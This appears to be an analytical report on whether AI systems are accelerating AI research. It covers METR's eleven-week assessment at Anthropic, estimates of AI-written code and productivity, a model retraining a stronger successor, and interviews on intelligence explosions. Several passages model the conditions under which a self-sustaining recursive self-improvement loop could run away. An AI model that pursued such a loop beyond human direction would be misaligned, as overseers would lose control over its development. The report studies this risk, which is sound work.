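METR's time horizon has risen fairly smoothly. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted the data better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But the same proportional increase in the time tasks take people does not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's time horizon from two minutes to 30, which would look like a jump. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more improvement than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

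TasteVal provides the best sign of a threshold. Until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, models' efficiency at choosing experiments doubled with every 15.7-point gain on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points. This could be because choosing experiments well requires some minimum of general ability, or because developers changed how they trained their models. The final scores from the same attempts show no clear break, and neither do the models' predictions of experimental results, which have improved gradually since GPT-4 Turbo. Even efficiency only began to improve faster, with no sudden leap from failure to success.

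### From a better researcher to a better builder

Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that AI research falls below the threshold for a self-sustaining feedback loop, but they left out improvements in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used their own result to include those improvements. They calculated that the loop would then sustain itself for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues considered plausible, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under the more favorable values, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that gains on small, well-scored tasks carry over to the much larger experiments at AI companies.

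Chen and colleagues came closest to testing successor design. They had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the early version's score for good behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. A model can thus help to improve a stronger one, but people had specified the ten behaviours to correct and allowed Sonnet 5 to change only the training data. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the retrained model was better at AI research.

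Researchers could test whether an AI system can build a better builder than itself by applying Chen, Zhu and Zheng's fair test to whole models. One system would build a successor, and both would then try to improve copies of a third model. The successor would be the better builder if its copy became the better AI researcher, as measured on new tasks. The systems would also have to choose their own research questions, because that is the part of the work where models now seem weakest. Evidence of a runaway would require many such rounds on a fixed stock of chips, with each equal gain in research ability taking less time than the last.

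## Records and interviews from inside AI companies

AI companies already use their best models to help build the next ones, on projects far larger than outside evaluators can set up. If a feedback loop has started, the first signs should appear in the companies' own records.

### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

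Anthropic has also looked for signs of better research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, gave Claude the record up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, a new model in spring 2026, won 64%. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, the result shows that the models improved but not that Claude has better judgement than its users.

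Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data on the first measure and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

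OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

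### Why these shares don't measure progress

The share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If staff write as much code as before and AI adds four lines for every one of theirs, AI's share is 80% even if the extra lines are barely useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they didn't speed up the next model's development by four years.

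Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too. If researchers spend a third of their time writing code and AI cuts that time to zero, they finish their work only 1.5 times as fast.

OpenAI's 46% covers only the tasks that staff chose to hand over. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the figure could stay at 46% while the agents become much more useful. The benefit also depends on how long it takes to explain a task and check the result. Suppose a three-hour task takes half an hour to explain and check, and a person has to do it from scratch if the agent fails. At a 79% success rate, delegating the task reduces the average time to about 1.1 hours. At 25%, the average is 2.75 hours, which saves only 15 minutes. If explaining and checking take a full hour at that lower success rate, delegating takes longer than doing the task without the agent.

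In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, on one literal reading of the claim, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do all their work four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. He considered a gain that large very unlikely.

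Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked from the amount of code instead and concluded that an eightfold increase implies coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity under every standard economic model he tried. For instance, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as what the same researchers wrote before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

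People's estimates of how much AI helps them also depend on what they are asked. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One possible reason is that AI helps most with tasks that people would otherwise have skipped because they weren't worth the time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these figures describe the work that goes into a model, but METR also tried to measure how fast the models themselves were improving. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and a week later it published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held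 about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The data included models that Anthropic had never released. METR could place these on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date when most employees gained access to each model. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

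| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

By the main estimate, the index rose almost as much in one year as it would have in two at the earlier rate. The interval around this estimate is too narrow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

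Chalmers's problem with scales of intelligence affects this measurement. The acceleration is larger if the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, because recent models have then improved more, and smaller if they are closer together. At 1.1 there is almost none. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

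The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR also used evidence besides the index, but readers can't see most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to say where the missing evidence affected its conclusions. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter. Even the METR team, which knew all of the evidence, did not all agree that progress had doubled.

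Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

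### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff accounts were mixed. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees had no agreed view of how much was due to AI.

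Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high because it leaves out growth in research compute, which runs the experiments. He uses an equation from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They then have K times as many ideas to test, which gives the company a strong reason to provide K times as much research compute. If K is 2, the extra labour makes progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, and the extra compute makes it another 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast, which together double the rate of progress. Measured by the exponents, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. AI's share of the acceleration is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

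This argument's weakness is that it relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. The company was already adding chips before October 2025, so new chips can explain an acceleration only if research compute began to grow faster at that point. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals don't show how much went to research or whether research spending began to grow faster.

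If research compute did grow faster, METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because "caused by AI" can include or exclude indirect effects. The extra chips contributed to progress, but Anthropic may have assigned them to research only because AI had produced so many more ideas to test. In that case AI was indirectly responsible for their contribution too. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips doesn't grow, so the relevant share is the smaller one, which leaves out the extra chips' contribution. A company could still move chips from serving customers to research, but once it had moved them all, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.46.

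Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has four steps:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. For better software alone to double the overall pace, software progress has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. That is what follows if software used to supply between half and two-thirds of the improvement.
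2. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, as is AI's part in it, so she widens this range to 2 to 3.
3. Software progress itself needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the figure has to be higher by now, maybe about 10.

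Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and the match depends on the assumption about compute that Tadepalli disputes. If compute had grown in step with labour, researchers would need to be only 2.5 times as productive, not about six times, to make software progress 2.5 times as fast.

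### What AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers what they thought would happen. They held the interviews in August and September 2025, before this acceleration began. They had invited 182 people and interviewed everyone who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

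The questions covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies and governments would respond, and the risks and remedies. Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. OpenAI's results from a year later only partly fit this order, because its agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models.

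They disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may have known more, because they had seen unreleased models and internal plans. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join those companies, and employees have a financial interest in its success. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

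It is also somewhat unclear what participants were agreeing or disagreeing with. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for them as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", leading to exponential growth. Exponential growth isn't a runaway, so a participant who accepted the idea could have been expecting either one.

Many participants thought outsiders would see less and less. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. The reasons were mostly commercial. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries, so selling access would be a waste. On the other side, a startup founder said that companies have to raise billions of dollars every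 year and need products to show investors.

### Witnesses with something at stake

About one in seven people invited took part in the interviews. Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through personal recommendations. Researchers who consider the subject a waste of time had little reason to accept, but the team also asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which should have widened the range of opinions. Interviews like these are good for learning what mechanisms and obstacles experts have in mind, but the result of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe.

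Anthropic has reasons to report both high and low estimates of how much AI contributes to its work. Tom's Hardware notes that the company's figures on AI-written code were unaudited and came out days after it had filed to sell shares to the public, when impressive numbers would be useful. But the company's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI, which gives it a reason to keep its estimate below that level. Cotra thinks METR's results show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, while the company told investors only that it "may imminently" do so.

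Dates and test scores are less prone to wishful thinking than opinions are. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions weren't detailed enough. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions in the later assessment, which makes it a more reliable source than the company. But Anthropic could refuse requests for data, and METR didn't ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't repeat the company's tests.

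### A jump, a faster pace or a runaway

A rise in test scores could come from a single jump, after which progress continues at the old pace. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could support this reading, with the jump at Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump may have happened because Mythos Preview was unusually large for its date, in which case progress would slow down once training compute returned to its trend. METR's later data count against a single jump, because the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included newer internal models. METR is also confident that training compute was not the cause, which removes the most obvious reason to expect a return to the old pace.

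The records therefore support a real speed-up, which has probably lasted for about a year, but they don't show a loop that keeps accelerating. METR's main estimate compares the average pace in two periods, while a runaway would require the pace to keep rising within the second. One year of noisy scores is too little data to show whether it did.

Faster progress would be important if it lasted, even if it didn't keep accelerating. Cotra points out that the number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate, while the difficulty of finding improvements is rising faster. AI would therefore have to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its former speed. If AI had given researchers a single boost and then stopped improving, the pace would gradually fall back. But under the standard growth equation that could take years, so one year of faster progress can't rule out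 a one-time gain.

Acceleration could also come from a loop in which AI does no research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes one in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Todd also shows that total revenue can be a misleading measure of acceleration. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it. That effect ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

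Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes, however, that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. The lack of a bottleneck would make compounding possible, but it isn't evidence that compounding has begun. METR mostly described AI helping people do research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training.
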